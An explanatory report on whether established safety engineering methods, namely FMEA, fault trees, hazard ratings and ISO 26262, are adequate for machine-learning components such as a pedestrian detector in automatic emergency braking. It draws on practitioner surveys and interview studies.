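# Whether FMEA, ISO 26262 and other established safety methods are adequate for machine-learning systems

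## How safety engineering works and what a learned component changes

Safety engineers try to keep machines from injuring people. In cars, aircraft and industrial plant, they rely on analysis techniques and written standards, most of which predate the current use of machine learning. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common technique for listing how each part of a system can fail. ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for the electronics and software of road vehicles. Both suit systems whose behaviour people specify, write and inspect. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether the established methods are adequate for such components.

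### From hazards to a safety case

In a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, a camera behind the windscreen might film the road while a neural network marks the people in each image. A controller, written in ordinary code, applies full braking when the car is about to hit one of them. The driver does everything else. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a working system of this kind, SMIRK, which runs only in a simulator. SMIRK also has a radar. When the radar shows that an object is less than four seconds from collision, the network decides whether the object is a pedestrian.

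Conventional development starts with hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Hard braking for no reason is a hazard because, although it may only frighten the driver on an empty road, it can kill when a lorry is close behind. In a workshop, the SMIRK team identified two hazards: a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", where the car brakes although it should not. These are the two ways to break the requirement that the car shall brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. Reducing one hazard can make the other worse. For example, a bus needs a longer distance to stop than a car and so has to detect people earlier, but *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) notes that earlier detection may bring more false alarms.

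Engineers rate each hazard and write a safety goal for it, for instance that the car shall not brake hard without cause. They derive system requirements from the goal, then software requirements, then an architecture of separate components, and finally a design for each component that is detailed enough to code. Testers work back up through the same levels, checking each unit against its design, the assembled software against the architecture, and the finished software against the safety requirements. Engineers call this scheme the V-model, with derivation as the left arm of the V and testing as the right. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the left arm presupposes a full specification of every component, because each refinement needs something to be verified against.

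At the end, the developers gather the analyses, test reports and reviews into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. Assessors use the safety case to judge the product.

### Failures, analyses and standards

Engineers distinguish between random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure comes from physical wear and occurs at an unpredictable time, as when a solder joint cracks. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification or design and recurs whenever the conditions that expose the mistake recur. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, these conditions include particular combinations of inputs and incomplete sensor readings. Engineers can measure the rate of random failures over many copies of a part and offset them with a spare,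 but a second copy of a faulty program repeats the fault. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, reports in a comparison of six safety standards that most software-related accidents stem from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

FMEA, one of three analyses that recur in this work, goes from the bottom up. For each part, the analyst records how it can fail, what would follow and how bad that would be. For example, if the camera cable breaks, no image arrives and the car cannot detect pedestrians.

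Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Unnecessary braking, for example, might require both a false radar object and a false pedestrian detection, or only a defective brake controller. If the faults are independent and have known rates, the analyst can calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

Engineers carry out hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) before the design exists. They list what the whole vehicle could do wrong and rate each hazard, and the ratings determine how strict all later safety work must be.

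The standards specify which of these steps companies should take and what they should document. IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronics in any industry. It dates from 1998, and its second edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical / electronic / programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), is a basic safety publication, meaning that committees for particular industries build on it. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles and covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from faults in electrical and electronic systems. The first edition, from 2011, applied to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The main changes listed in the foreword to the second edition (ISO, 2018) include requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles and guidance for semiconductors, but nothing on machine learning. Work on a third edition was just starting in January 2024, when *Developments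 in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2024) gave late 2027 as its likely date.

### Rating a hazard

Under ISO 26262, analysts assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). They first pair the hazard with a driving situation, because unintended braking is more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park. Then they grade the pair on three scales, which Becker and colleagues reproduce from the standard.

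| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
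| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Unintended full braking at speed with traffic behind can cause a fatal rear-end collision, so its severity is S3. Cars travel in traffic on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the fault occurs, so the quality of the brake controller doesn't affect it. Controllability measures whether the people involved, including the driver behind, can still prevent the harm. If between 90 and 99 per cent of drivers could do so, the class is C2.

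A matrix in the standard assigns ASIL C to S3, E4 and C2, whose numbers add up to 9. As long as no class is zero, the sum determines the level: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM ("quality management"), which means the company's ordinary quality process is enough.

Other analysts have reached similar ratings. Becker and colleagues assigned ASIL C to excessive braking by a city bus's automatic emergency-braking system, such as braking with nothing in the vehicle's path. For passenger cars, they cite a range of ASIL B to C from guidance by SAE, the vehicle engineers' standards body. But the SMIRK team judged the controllability of ghost braking to be "very low", reasoning that the driver has no chance to counteract it. If that corresponds to C3, and severity stays at S3 and exposure at E4, the same hazard is ASIL D.

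The rating is partly a judgement about how people react, and analysts make it early. The Volpe Center observes that a sound controllability value would require testing a statistically valid sample of drivers on a design that does not yet exist. In its example, a car using adaptive cruise control is on a tightly curved exit ramp, where the radar may lose the vehicle ahead. Severity is S3, but low exposure and assumed easy control reduce the rating for that situation to QM. The hazard as a whole takes the worst rating across all situations. Defining a situation too narrowly also lowers the rating, because "on a wet bridge at dusk behind a motorcycle" is so rare that hardly any risk remains. The standard therefore calls for broad descriptions. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, avoids these difficulties by grading software on severity alone.

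Borg and colleagues gave a missed pedestrian the highest severity rating but called controllability high, since the driver can brake. With S3, E4 and C1, the hazard is rated ASIL B, two levels below the D that their reading implies for ghost braking. The lower rating depends on an attentive driver. In a robotaxi, which has no driver, C1 becomes C3 and the rating rises from B to D, even with the same camera and network.

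A hazard's ASIL carries over to the safety goal and to every requirement under it. A higher level demands more rigorous development, which affects the choice of analyses, tests and design features, the amount of documentation and the independence of the reviewers. For example, Salay and colleagues report that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 recommends graceful degradation, which means shedding functions in steps instead of stopping outright, for error handling at ASIL A and B and strongly recommends it at C and D. It makes no recommendation for independent parallel redundancy at A and B, recommends it at C, and strongly recommends it only at D. The ASIL does not set a permitted failure rate for software, and the theory is instead that more careful work leaves fewer mistakes.

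### What changes when the component learns

The network learns to recognise pedestrians from labelled examples, not from a rule that someone writes. People collect images of roads and draw a labelled box around every person in them. A training algorithm passes the images through the network, compares the network's boxes with the ones people drew, and adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this many times. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) describes YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a popular family of detectors. A trained YOLO network divides an image into a grid, and the cell that contains the centre of an object has to produce a box, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. SMIRK also uses a YOLO network.

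The dispute over whether established safety methods are adequate centres on four features of a learned component: it has no complete specification, people cannot read its parameters as logic, its errors depend on the input, and its behaviour changes with retraining or distribution shift.

"Identify pedestrians" works as a requirement at the top of the V, where an engineer can trace it to the hazard of hitting somebody, but it is hard to specify in detail one level down. The definition presumably has to cover a person on foot, but also someone in a wheelchair, someone half hidden by a parked van, and a child in a costume. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, suggest that such human categories may be impossible to specify in full, and that examples have to do part of the job. Developers can still write partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than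 nine feet tall, and use them to reject some false detections. For the rest, the training images serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete.

A colleague of the programmer can go through the brake controller line by line and ask what happens if a radar reading is missing. They can't review the neural network this way, because it is a very long list of decimal numbers. People can interpret some other learned models fairly well. Salay and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian network for weather forecasting, whose nodes stand for things like temperature and type of precipitation. Neural networks, the usual choice for camera images, are among the hardest to interpret.

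A trained network's errors don't fit neatly into either of the two classical kinds of failure, systematic failures and random hardware failures. Once the network's parameters are fixed, the same image usually produces the same output. If the network misses a woman in a dark coat against a hedge, it will usually miss her again in the same picture, which makes the error systematic by the usual definition. But there is no faulty line of code to correct, so developers use failure rates, as they would for worn hardware. For example, the requirements for SMIRK allow the network to miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.

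If misses in successive images were independent, a 7 per cent miss rate would make the probability of five in a row 0.07 to the fifth power, or about 1.7 in a million. But SMIRK processes ten images a second, and consecutive images of the same pedestrian and background are nearly identical, so misses tend to occur together. Multiplying the probabilities, which works well in fault trees for cables and relays, would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of repeated misses. Partly for this reason, SMIRK has a separate requirement that in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the network must miss no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.

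The rates are less informative than they look for two further reasons. Salay and colleagues note that training and test images contain few of the rare situations in which an error is most dangerous. The confidence score also does not reliably flag errors, because a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence when the input is unlike anything in its training data, a problem Vonderhaar and colleagues raise several times.

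Lastly, a learned component's behaviour can change each time it is trained. Training usually starts from random parameter values and can reach many good solutions, so Salay and colleagues warn that even a second run on the same images may produce a different network. If engineers add a thousand pictures of people in dark coats, the new version may detect a pedestrian the old one missed but miss someone the old one detected. With ordinary code, an engineer can often confine a change to one module and keep the earlier evidence for the others. Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) accordingly say in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* that linear processes such as the V-model offer limited flexibility for modern machine learning.

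Operating conditions can also change while the parameters stay fixed. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a component was trained or tested and the data it receives in use. New street furniture, an unusually snowy winter or a different vehicle can cause it. Specialists told Becker and colleagues that sensors sit in a different place on a bus than on a car, so developers may have to retrain the detector for the new point of view, even though the pedestrians are the same.

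ISO 26262 defines a hazard more narrowly than engineers generally do, as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Ghost braking can result from a malfunction, such as a damaged memory chip that corrupts the network's output. The car can also brake in the same way with every part working, because the network outputs "pedestrian" for a shadow. Engineers call the second case a functional insufficiency. Ward places it under a companion standard, ISO 21448, or SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), which covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken.

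### Three meanings of "adequate"

People who argue over whether the established methods are adequate for learned components may be asking any of three things.

"Adequate" may mean applicable, in that an engineer can carry out the prescribed step on a neural network. Engineers can't review a network line by line as they would code, at least without heavy adaptation, but they can, in a sense, apply FMEA to it. Salay and colleagues argue that every fault in a learned component, whatever its origin, ends as an incorrect output for some input, and that the existing failure analysis carries over because most ordinary software fails the same way. The FMEA table would include an uncontroversial row such as "network misses pedestrian; car does not brake; possible death".

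By "adequate", people may mean sufficient to find the hazards. The SMIRK workshop identified the missed pedestrian and the ghost braking without any knowledge of the network's interior, so the old method worked at the level of the vehicle. It did not identify conditions such as the dark coat and the hedge. Being able to fill in the form does not show whether some other analysis would find them, or how many such conditions remain when the analysts stop.

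"Adequate" may also mean sufficient to justify releasing the car for sale. The Volpe Center points out that under ISO 26262 developers compile the safety case from the documents of the process and use it to demonstrate that they followed the process, while elsewhere in safety engineering the term means an argument that the system itself will be acceptably safe in its setting. For a brake controller in ordinary code, showing that developers followed the process may come close to showing that the system is safe, if careful work leaves few mistakes. For the network, a company could have every document in order and still not know how often its cars will fail to brake for somebody.

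## What safety practitioners say about their standards and methods

Safety practitioners look for hazards, carry out analyses such as FMEA, design countermeasures and assess the results. They have used the established methods on many products, so they should notice where the methods stop working. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2019) surveyed practitioners for *System Safety Practice*. Between 1 July and 25 September 2017, they advertised an online questionnaire in LinkedIn groups, on mailing lists and through other professional channels, and personally invited more than twenty people. They received 124 responses, 93 of them complete.

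Aerospace (54 people) and automotive and transport (51) were the most common fields, though respondents could choose more than one. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States were the countries they named most often, and their experience ranged fairly evenly from under three years to over 25. They knew the older methods far better than the newer System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions, including cases where no part has failed. Ninety knew FMEA or a close relative, and 78 knew fault trees, but only 16 knew the family of methods that includes STPA.

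### Ratings by field of application

One question asked how adequate the applicable safety standards and methods are "in ensuring safety" in each of seven fields. The table shows how many people chose each answer.

| Field | Not adequate | Slightly adequate | Adequate | Very adequate | Do not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 48 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 22 |
| Self-adaptive systems | 31 | 26 | 11 | 0 | 32 |
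| Automated driving | 30 | 33 | 13 | 3 | 22 |
| Distributed networked systems | 31 | 27 | 16 | 1 | 26 |
| Drones | 28 | 21 | 17 | 1 | 32 |
| Automated air traffic control | 10 | 26 | 30 | 6 | 29 |
| Medical and healthcare | 7 | 25 | 27 | 5 | 36 |

AI and machine learning received the lowest adequacy ratings. Of the 79 people with an opinion, 48 (61 per cent) chose "not adequate" and nobody chose "very adequate". Seventy-nine people also had an opinion on automated driving, and 30 of them (38 per cent) chose "not adequate". The 72 people with an opinion on air traffic control divided evenly, with 36 choosing one of the lower two grades and 36 choosing one of the upper two.

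The scale is a little lopsided, since three of its four grades express at least some adequacy. Gleirscher and Nyokabi count "slightly adequate" as unfavourable, which makes 80 per cent of opinions on automated driving unfavourable. Counting it as mild approval instead makes 62 per cent favourable. Machine learning is the only one of the seven fields in which "not adequate" outnumbers all the other grades together, so its result is unfavourable either way.

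Automated driving scored much better than machine learning, which is odd because automated cars rely on neural networks to see the road. Perhaps respondents were thinking of the whole vehicle, including brakes, steering and a good deal of ordinary software that the standards do cover.

### A split over FMEA and fault trees

In a separate question, respondents said how far they agreed that conventional techniques such as FMEA and FTA have become too difficult to use for complex applications of recent technologies. Of the 97 who gave a view, 48 agreed, 31 disagreed and 18 were neutral. Another five did not know.

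Gleirscher and Nyokabi drew no clear conclusion from this, and the reason is partly arithmetic. They summarise each question by its median, the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, and they would accept the hypothesis that conventional methods are hard to apply only if the median was "agree" or "strongly agree". With 97 answers the median is the 49th. Counting up from the strongest disagreement, the people who disagreed fill places 1 to 31 and the neutral ones fill places 32 to 49. The median is therefore the very last neutral answer. If a single neutral respondent had ticked "agree", the median would have moved to "agree" and the hypothesis would have passed. (It had a second condition, about formal methods, which the answers met easily.)

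The finding on standards is much more robust than the other finding, which depends on a single answer. Gleirscher and Nyokabi required a median of "slightly adequate" or "not adequate" in at least five of the seven fields, and exactly five met the condition. Of those five, drones came closest to failing it, but 16 people would have had to change their rating to lift the median to "adequate". The counts are more informative than either result. About half of those with a view found FMEA and FTA too difficult for complex new technology, and about a third did not.

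The two findings conflict much less than they seem to, even though the question about the seven fields covered methods as well as standards. "Too difficult" refers to carrying out the technique, while "adequate in ensuring safety" refers to whether the result is enough, so an engineer could consistently call FMEA easy and the assurance inadequate.

*Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, has the same counts, but in it Gleirscher and Nyokabi discuss this weakness more openly. They write that they should have asked about adequacy instead of agreement, and that several questions would have measured it more reliably than one. They also list as a finding that their data give no clear general picture of the adequacy of practitioners' means. The 2019 version omits that finding, although it still describes respondents as undecided on whether conventional methods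 scale. They also broadened their finding on the seven fields to include methods. In 2018 they wrote that standards in highly automated fields "seem to be inadequate", and in 2019 that respondents rate the adequacy of both standards and methods there as low to very low. The later wording is more accurate because the question covered both, but someone who reads only the 2019 version gets a more negative picture of methods from the same answers.

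Respondents were more positive about formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving that it has a stated property. Of the 58 people who estimated the positive impact of formal methods on safety work, 17 expected a high impact, 23 medium, 15 low and 3 none. About a hundred people had rated the standards, and those who know little about formal methods, or think little of them, may have skipped this question. The scale also had no option for harm, such as money that a project could have spent better elsewhere. Gleirscher and Nyokabi treat the answers as beliefs, separate from the question of whether formal methods work, which Gleirscher and Marmsoler examined in a more detailed survey.

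### How much weight the survey can bear

Gleirscher and Nyokabi advertised their survey in online channels for practitioners, so the respondents were self-selected. Judging by the member counts they had for some channels, between 0.1 and 5 per cent of a channel's members responded. Their earlier work drew on an analysis of more than 200 posts from similar channels, which found members worried about the adequacy of their methods. Advertising in such channels may have attracted people with a grievance.

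A general grievance would not explain the pattern in the table, though, because largely the same people rated all seven fields. They split evenly on whether the methods were adequate for air traffic control and medicine, but judged them inadequate for machine learning. People who particularly distrust AI could still have been more likely to take part, and the data don't rule this out.

Twenty-nine people answered "do not know" when asked to judge air traffic control, although aerospace was the most common background in the sample. Only 22 gave that answer for machine learning, and few practitioners in 2017 can have taken a learned component through a full safety assessment. Some of the 79 opinions on machine learning must therefore rest on reputation or on general reasoning about neural networks. The number is unknown because experience with machine learning is not among the nine criteria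 by which Gleirscher and Nyokabi classify their respondents. Still, even if all 22 had chosen "adequate", 71 of 101 people would have picked one of the two lowest grades.

In the feedback field, respondents objected that the questionnaire ignored differences between industries, that terms meant different things to different people, and that some questions were leading. One observed that the scales could not capture a view like "I often highly agree and sometimes I strongly disagree". That complaint applies well to the question on FMEA and FTA, which covers two techniques and every recent technology in one statement. Gleirscher and Nyokabi suggest asking about each technique and standard separately. They also estimate that there are 100 to 1,000 times as many safety practitioners as they reached, and that general conclusions would need about twice as many responses.

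The survey's age is probably its most serious limitation. In the summer of 2017, the first edition of ISO 26262 was in force and ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, was still in development. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification that extends both to artificial intelligence in road vehicles, was not published until December 2024. A respondent who ticked "not adequate" was judging documents written with little thought of machine learning, so the answer isn't evidence against later ones.

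### What engineers find missing in ISO 26262

Other researchers have since held long interviews with people who build or assess machine-learning components. The samples are small, but participants could explain what they found inadequate, which tick-box questions don't allow.

Before co-writing the SMIRK study, Markus Borg had worked with the Swedish vehicle industry on the same problem. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports on six workshops with engineers from the project's industrial partners, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. The common example was a camera system that detects animals on the road. Participants wanted it to work in dusk, rain and sun glare without missing animals or braking for ones that weren't there. They called this robustness. The term has a textbook definition, but in the discussions they usually used it to mean "something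 you can trust".

Workshop participants raised questions about ISO 26262 that nobody could answer. They asked whether a neural network is a single software unit or a component made of several, and what the complete test coverage that the standard requires of software would mean for a network. They also asked which measure of accuracy engineers should write into the requirements, and whether testers should then verify against it. Because the standard sets target failure rates for hardware, they asked whether a wrong classification could count as a hardware failure.

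In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), a principal engineer says that ISO 26262 sets an acceptable number of faults per hour for hardware, but "takes a completely process oriented approach" for software. Developers of a neural network can measure its error rate, but the standard gives no acceptable rate to compare it with. This complaint is more precise than "not adequate", and readers can check it against the standard.

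Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked at five companies, including a start-up, a car maker and a telecommunications multinational, and two were academics with industrial experience. Two researchers sorted the statements into themes, and two others then matched the statements to the themes again to limit the effect of expectations. Five of the ten interviewees said that the safety standards in use at their companies give no suitable guidance for developing machine-learning models. The other five did not necessarily disagree, because the interviews were open conversations and they may have had no opinion or talked about something else.

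Alongside the workshops, Borg and colleagues ran an online survey of 49 practitioners, 20 of them in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine expected machine learning to become important in their organisation's safety-critical products. Twenty-nine also agreed, 20 of them strongly, that their organisation considers machine-learning features particularly difficult to verify and validate. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared.

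This survey's results agree with those of Gleirscher and Nyokabi, but the two surveys are closer to two samples of the same group than to independent confirmations. Both teams collected answers in July and August 2017, advertised in LinkedIn groups for safety-critical systems, and drew many of their respondents from Europe. Some people may well have answered both surveys.

Borg and colleagues conclude that the gap between machine learning and ISO 26262 probably calls for new standards instead of incremental updates to the old one. This is their own judgement, informed by the workshops and a review of 64 papers; their survey had no question on it. The 49 respondents rated the importance of various difficulties and the promise of various solutions. An engineer could find verification very hard and still want only an extra part in ISO 26262, so the study doesn't show that practitioners want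 a new standard.

### Experience in place of guidance on data

Gleirscher and Nyokabi asked safety practitioners which sources of knowledge are valuable for safety decisions. Of 97 respondents, 89 gave a high or very high rating to experience from earlier safety-related projects, and 80 of 95 did so for expert opinion. When asked about problems, 56 of 96 said that inexperienced safety engineers have a high negative impact on safety work, while 34 of 96 said this of vague standards, which came last among the seven problems listed.

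Engineers have few past projects to draw on for a learned component, compared with decades of them for a conventional brake controller. In the later interviews, engineers relied on whatever experience they had, most of all when handling data.

Training images stand in for a specification, so choosing them is a safety decision. Four of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed described a lack of guidelines for this choice, partly because teams select data by long-standing habits that nobody has properly documented. Six pointed to missing requirements for how varied the data should be or when a collection is complete. One developer, told to collect data under varying weather conditions, asked, "What does that mean?" Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Three said the operational design domain (the range of roads, weather and traffic for which a function is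 designed) was itself uncertain, so nobody can say which data would cover it. A requirements engineer added that ISO 26262 doesn't address whether the data are representative.

A team must keep its training images separate from its test images. *Data leakage* occurs when information passes from one set to the other. This happens easily with driving video, because successive frames are nearly identical. If developers split the frames between the two sets at random, the network is tested on near copies of images it trained on, and its test score is too high. A safety case that uses this score then overstates how well the car detects people.

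Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at a car maker about data leakage. The engineers came from two teams, one working on functions that monitor the driver and passengers and the other on functions that monitor the road. Two designed systems, six prepared data or built and tested models, and two verified the finished functions. All had some idea of what leakage is, and their basic definitions were similar, with the same data appearing in both the training and evaluation sets. Some of those who built the models used a broader definition. A data scientist with more than ten years' experience also counted evaluation data that are "very similar" to the training data. The broader definition matters for video because successive frames are never quite identical, so a check for exact duplicates would miss them.

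Machine-learning engineers saw data leakage as a question of how to split a dataset, while system designers and verification engineers considered whether the data represent real road conditions and cover enough scenarios. Babu and colleagues found that teams usually detect leakage through general caution or because a model performs strangely, and seldom with a dedicated tool. Prevention was more common than detection, but it depended mostly on experience and knowledge shared between colleagues.

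That might be good enough in a team with a ten-year veteran, but both system designers in the same group of interviewees had been in their current roles for about a year and a half at most. An assessor cannot tell from a test report who split the data or how much they knew. Babu and colleagues therefore recommend shared definitions, traceable handling of data and regular communication between roles. All ten interviewees worked for one company, so the study shows how the problem can arise in an organisation with mature software processes, but not how common it is in the industry.

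### Doubts about the remedies

Practitioners also disagree about what to do. The workshop participants liked the idea of a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a network's inputs or outputs in operation and triggers a safe reaction. They strongly encouraged Borg and colleagues to develop their preferred version, in which the monitor checks for images unlike those in the training data and hands over to conventional software when it finds one. One automotive architect in the survey similarly expected any autonomous driving to stay within "guard rails".

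People who have to specify such a monitor sounded less confident. Five of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed had trouble defining what it should measure and what its limits should be. They did not know how a network's confidence score relates to correct behaviour, so they could not say which value should trigger a reaction. A developer of automated driving systems pointed out that a car has little computing power to spare. A second check also rejects some correct detections, so the system as a whole recognises fewer real objects.

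One function developer also objected in principle to resting the whole safety argument on the monitor when engineers cannot show that the network is safe. The developer said that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor" and thought that the two together should make the system safe. A functional safety manager raised a practical difficulty with combining them. When a component with an ASIL rating shares a computer with one developed only under ordinary quality management, engineers have to prove that the unrated component cannot corrupt the other's memory or messages.

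Several of these complaints stem from the difficulty of seeing inside the network. Engineers normally work out how a component fails by dividing it into smaller parts and tracing a fault from one to the next. Four interviewees said they could see only the model's inputs and outputs. When a car did something wrong, one of them could not tell whether the error was in classifying an object, planning a path or carrying out the plan.

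Salay and colleagues argue that failure analysis carries over to learned components. The interviewees would probably agree when it comes to the wrong output and its effects. But they have trouble finding a cause, and without one they do not know what to look for while the car is driving.

Some of the opacity comes from suppliers rather than the technology. The same developer said of the supplier that had built the model, "they don't want to tell us". A carmaker could presumably change this through its contracts, without a revision of ISO 26262 or a new analysis technique.

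Testing in simulation was the most popular remedy in the survey by Borg and colleagues. Of the 49 respondents, 18 rated simulated test cases extremely promising and another 12 moderately promising. In the 64 papers of the literature review, by contrast, formal methods were the most common proposal, followed by control theory and probabilistic methods. The practitioners found these only moderately promising and rated probabilistic methods lowest.

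This need not contradict Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey, in which 40 of 58 people said formal methods bring a medium or high benefit, because the two teams asked about different things. Gleirscher and Nyokabi asked about safety work in general, which includes brake controllers and railway signalling, where engineers can write down exactly what the software should do. The other team asked about machine learning, where the lack of such a description is the main obstacle. An engineer could rate formal methods highly for the controller in SMIRK and still expect little from them for its pedestrian detector.

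Neither group had much practice in combining safety work with machine learning. No respondent to the survey by Borg and colleagues claimed to be an expert in machine learning. Twenty-five had a basic awareness of it, 16 could implement a solution alone or with guidance, and eight knew nothing about it. The respondents may have been enthusiastic about simulation partly because it was familiar, as car makers already use it for other purposes.

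### Where practitioners agree and where they differ

Hardly anyone in these studies defended the standards of the time as good enough for machine learning. The eight people out of 101 who chose "adequate" in 2017 came closest. Respondents also widely agreed that safety takes more than preventing failures, and 85 of 95 rejected the statement that a lack of failures reduces the need for safety work. That reliable parts do not make a safe system is also the premise of ISO 21448.

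Differences between industries are harder to establish. Gleirscher and Nyokabi tested whether people who use automotive standards agree more than people who use aerospace standards that FMEA and FTA have become too difficult. They found no significant difference (p = 0.54, against a threshold of 0.05). They did report that the automotive group feels more need to adapt its skills to new technology (p = 0.048), but this is weak evidence because it was one of five such tests. If there were no real differences, five independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 23 per cent of the time. In the 2018 version, they give a p-value of 0.09 for the same comparison, which is not significant.

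Aerospace has worked on the problem for longer. Of the papers that Borg and colleagues reviewed, 29 appeared between 2002 and 2007, most of them about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers. An experienced aerospace manager said in the survey that people had called machine learning "neural nets" thirty years earlier. The manager thought that machine learning shifts the emphasis of safety engineering towards resilience, because a wrong classification becomes a hazard that the rest of the system has to be ready for. Other respondents saw a sharper break, and one wrote that an "end of predictability" demands a new paradigm. Borg and colleagues recommend that car makers learn from the aviation work, although a flight controller handles only a handful of sensor readings, compared with the millions of pixels from a road camera.

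Practitioners' knowledge of machine learning seems to affect their views more than their industry does. In the same survey, respondents with greater proficiency gave more weight to two difficulties in particular, the opacity of networks (a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated) and the number of possible inputs, which is far too large to test (0.54). Borg and colleagues suggest that non-experts find these two problems hard to grasp. If so, safety engineers who are new to machine learning may underrate the features that separate it from ordinary software, and a survey of safety engineers in general would understate the concern.

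Gleirscher and Nyokabi also found no significant difference between engineers' and researchers' views of the old techniques (p = 0.22). They take this as a sign that academics did not skew their results, but by their own rule a non-significant result supports no conclusion either way. It is more reassuring that only four of the 124 respondents described themselves solely as academic researchers.

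How far these opinions can settle the dispute depends on what "adequate" means. If it means that engineers can carry out the prescribed steps, practitioners are the best source of evidence. For example, a developer's report that no standard explains how much of the training data should show dark conditions is close to direct evidence, and others can confirm it by reading the standards.

If "adequate" means that the method finds the hazards, practitioners are less able to judge, because they rarely learn what an analysis has missed until something goes wrong. To find out, researchers would have to give several teams the same learned component, have each team apply a different method, and compare the lists of hazards. None of the surveys and interviews described here did that. If "adequate" means that the evidence justifies selling the car, practitioners could all agree that it does, or that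 it doesn't, and still be wrong, because survey respondents cannot observe how often the car will fail.

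## The case that ISO 26262 does not fit learned software

Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists techniques for each step of software development, from safety requirements to final tests. Critics object that many of these techniques assume there is source code that somebody wrote from a specification. They argue that engineers either cannot apply such techniques to a trained network or learn very little by doing so. After workshops with Swedish vehicle engineers, Borg and colleagues concluded that the standard "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks).

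### Part 6 step by step

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) goes through Part 6 requirement by requirement, extending the analysis the two published with Queiroz the year before. It assumes that the network is one unit in an otherwise ordinary program, like the pedestrian detector in SMIRK.

Under ISO 26262, software development starts with safety requirements detailed enough to build each unit from. Writing them exposes gaps and contradictions early, and engineers later check the software against them. For the detector, engineers can write "report every pedestrian within 50 metres", but they can't turn this into rules about pixels, so they have little to check the detector against.

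To design the architecture, engineers divide the program into small components with clear interfaces, so that an assessor can understand each one. Part 6 also lists six ways to detect errors while the program runs and four ways to handle them. This step suits neural networks better than the others do. A check that a number lies within its permitted range works equally well whether code or a network produced the number, though a plausibility check works only to the extent that somebody can state what is plausible. The division into components stops at the edge of the network. Any division of labour inside the network emerges in training and, as Salay and colleagues pointed out, can change arbitrarily when developers retrain it on slightly different data.

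Part 6 has ten design principles for the source code of each unit. For instance, a function should have one entry and one exit, and programmers should not use one variable name for two things. These rules prevent confusion that hides bugs. But the code that runs a network is generic, and it could meet all ten rules while the network mistakes shadows for people, because that behaviour comes from the parameters.

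Colleagues then review the unit in a walk-through or inspection. They can do this for the brake controller but not for the network's parameters, which is a real loss. If reviewers could read the network's logic, they could spot bad reasoning even without a specification, because, as Salay and Czarnecki remark, everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians.

Static analysis uses software tools to examine code without running it. The tools look for problems such as unreachable instructions and variables that are read before they are set. They would find little wrong with a neural network's code, since practically every image takes the same path through it. Researchers have built other tools that analyse the network's parameters, but somebody has to state the property to check.

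Unit testing is easier to apply to a neural network, because most of it checks only inputs and outputs. Testers can even adapt fault injection, which means damaging the software on purpose to see what happens, by altering the network's parameters at random. Failed tests are harder to deal with. Salay and Czarnecki read Part 6 as treating every failure on the test set as serious, at every ASIL. That is reasonable for ordinary code, since developers can correct every error they know of. But a network normally fails some of its tests, and Part 6 does not allow software the small error rate that the standard allows hardware.

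A network can also pass a test for the wrong reason, for example by detecting a pedestrian because of the zebra crossing underneath. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose a new requirement to establish why each test passed or failed, which again takes some insight into the network.

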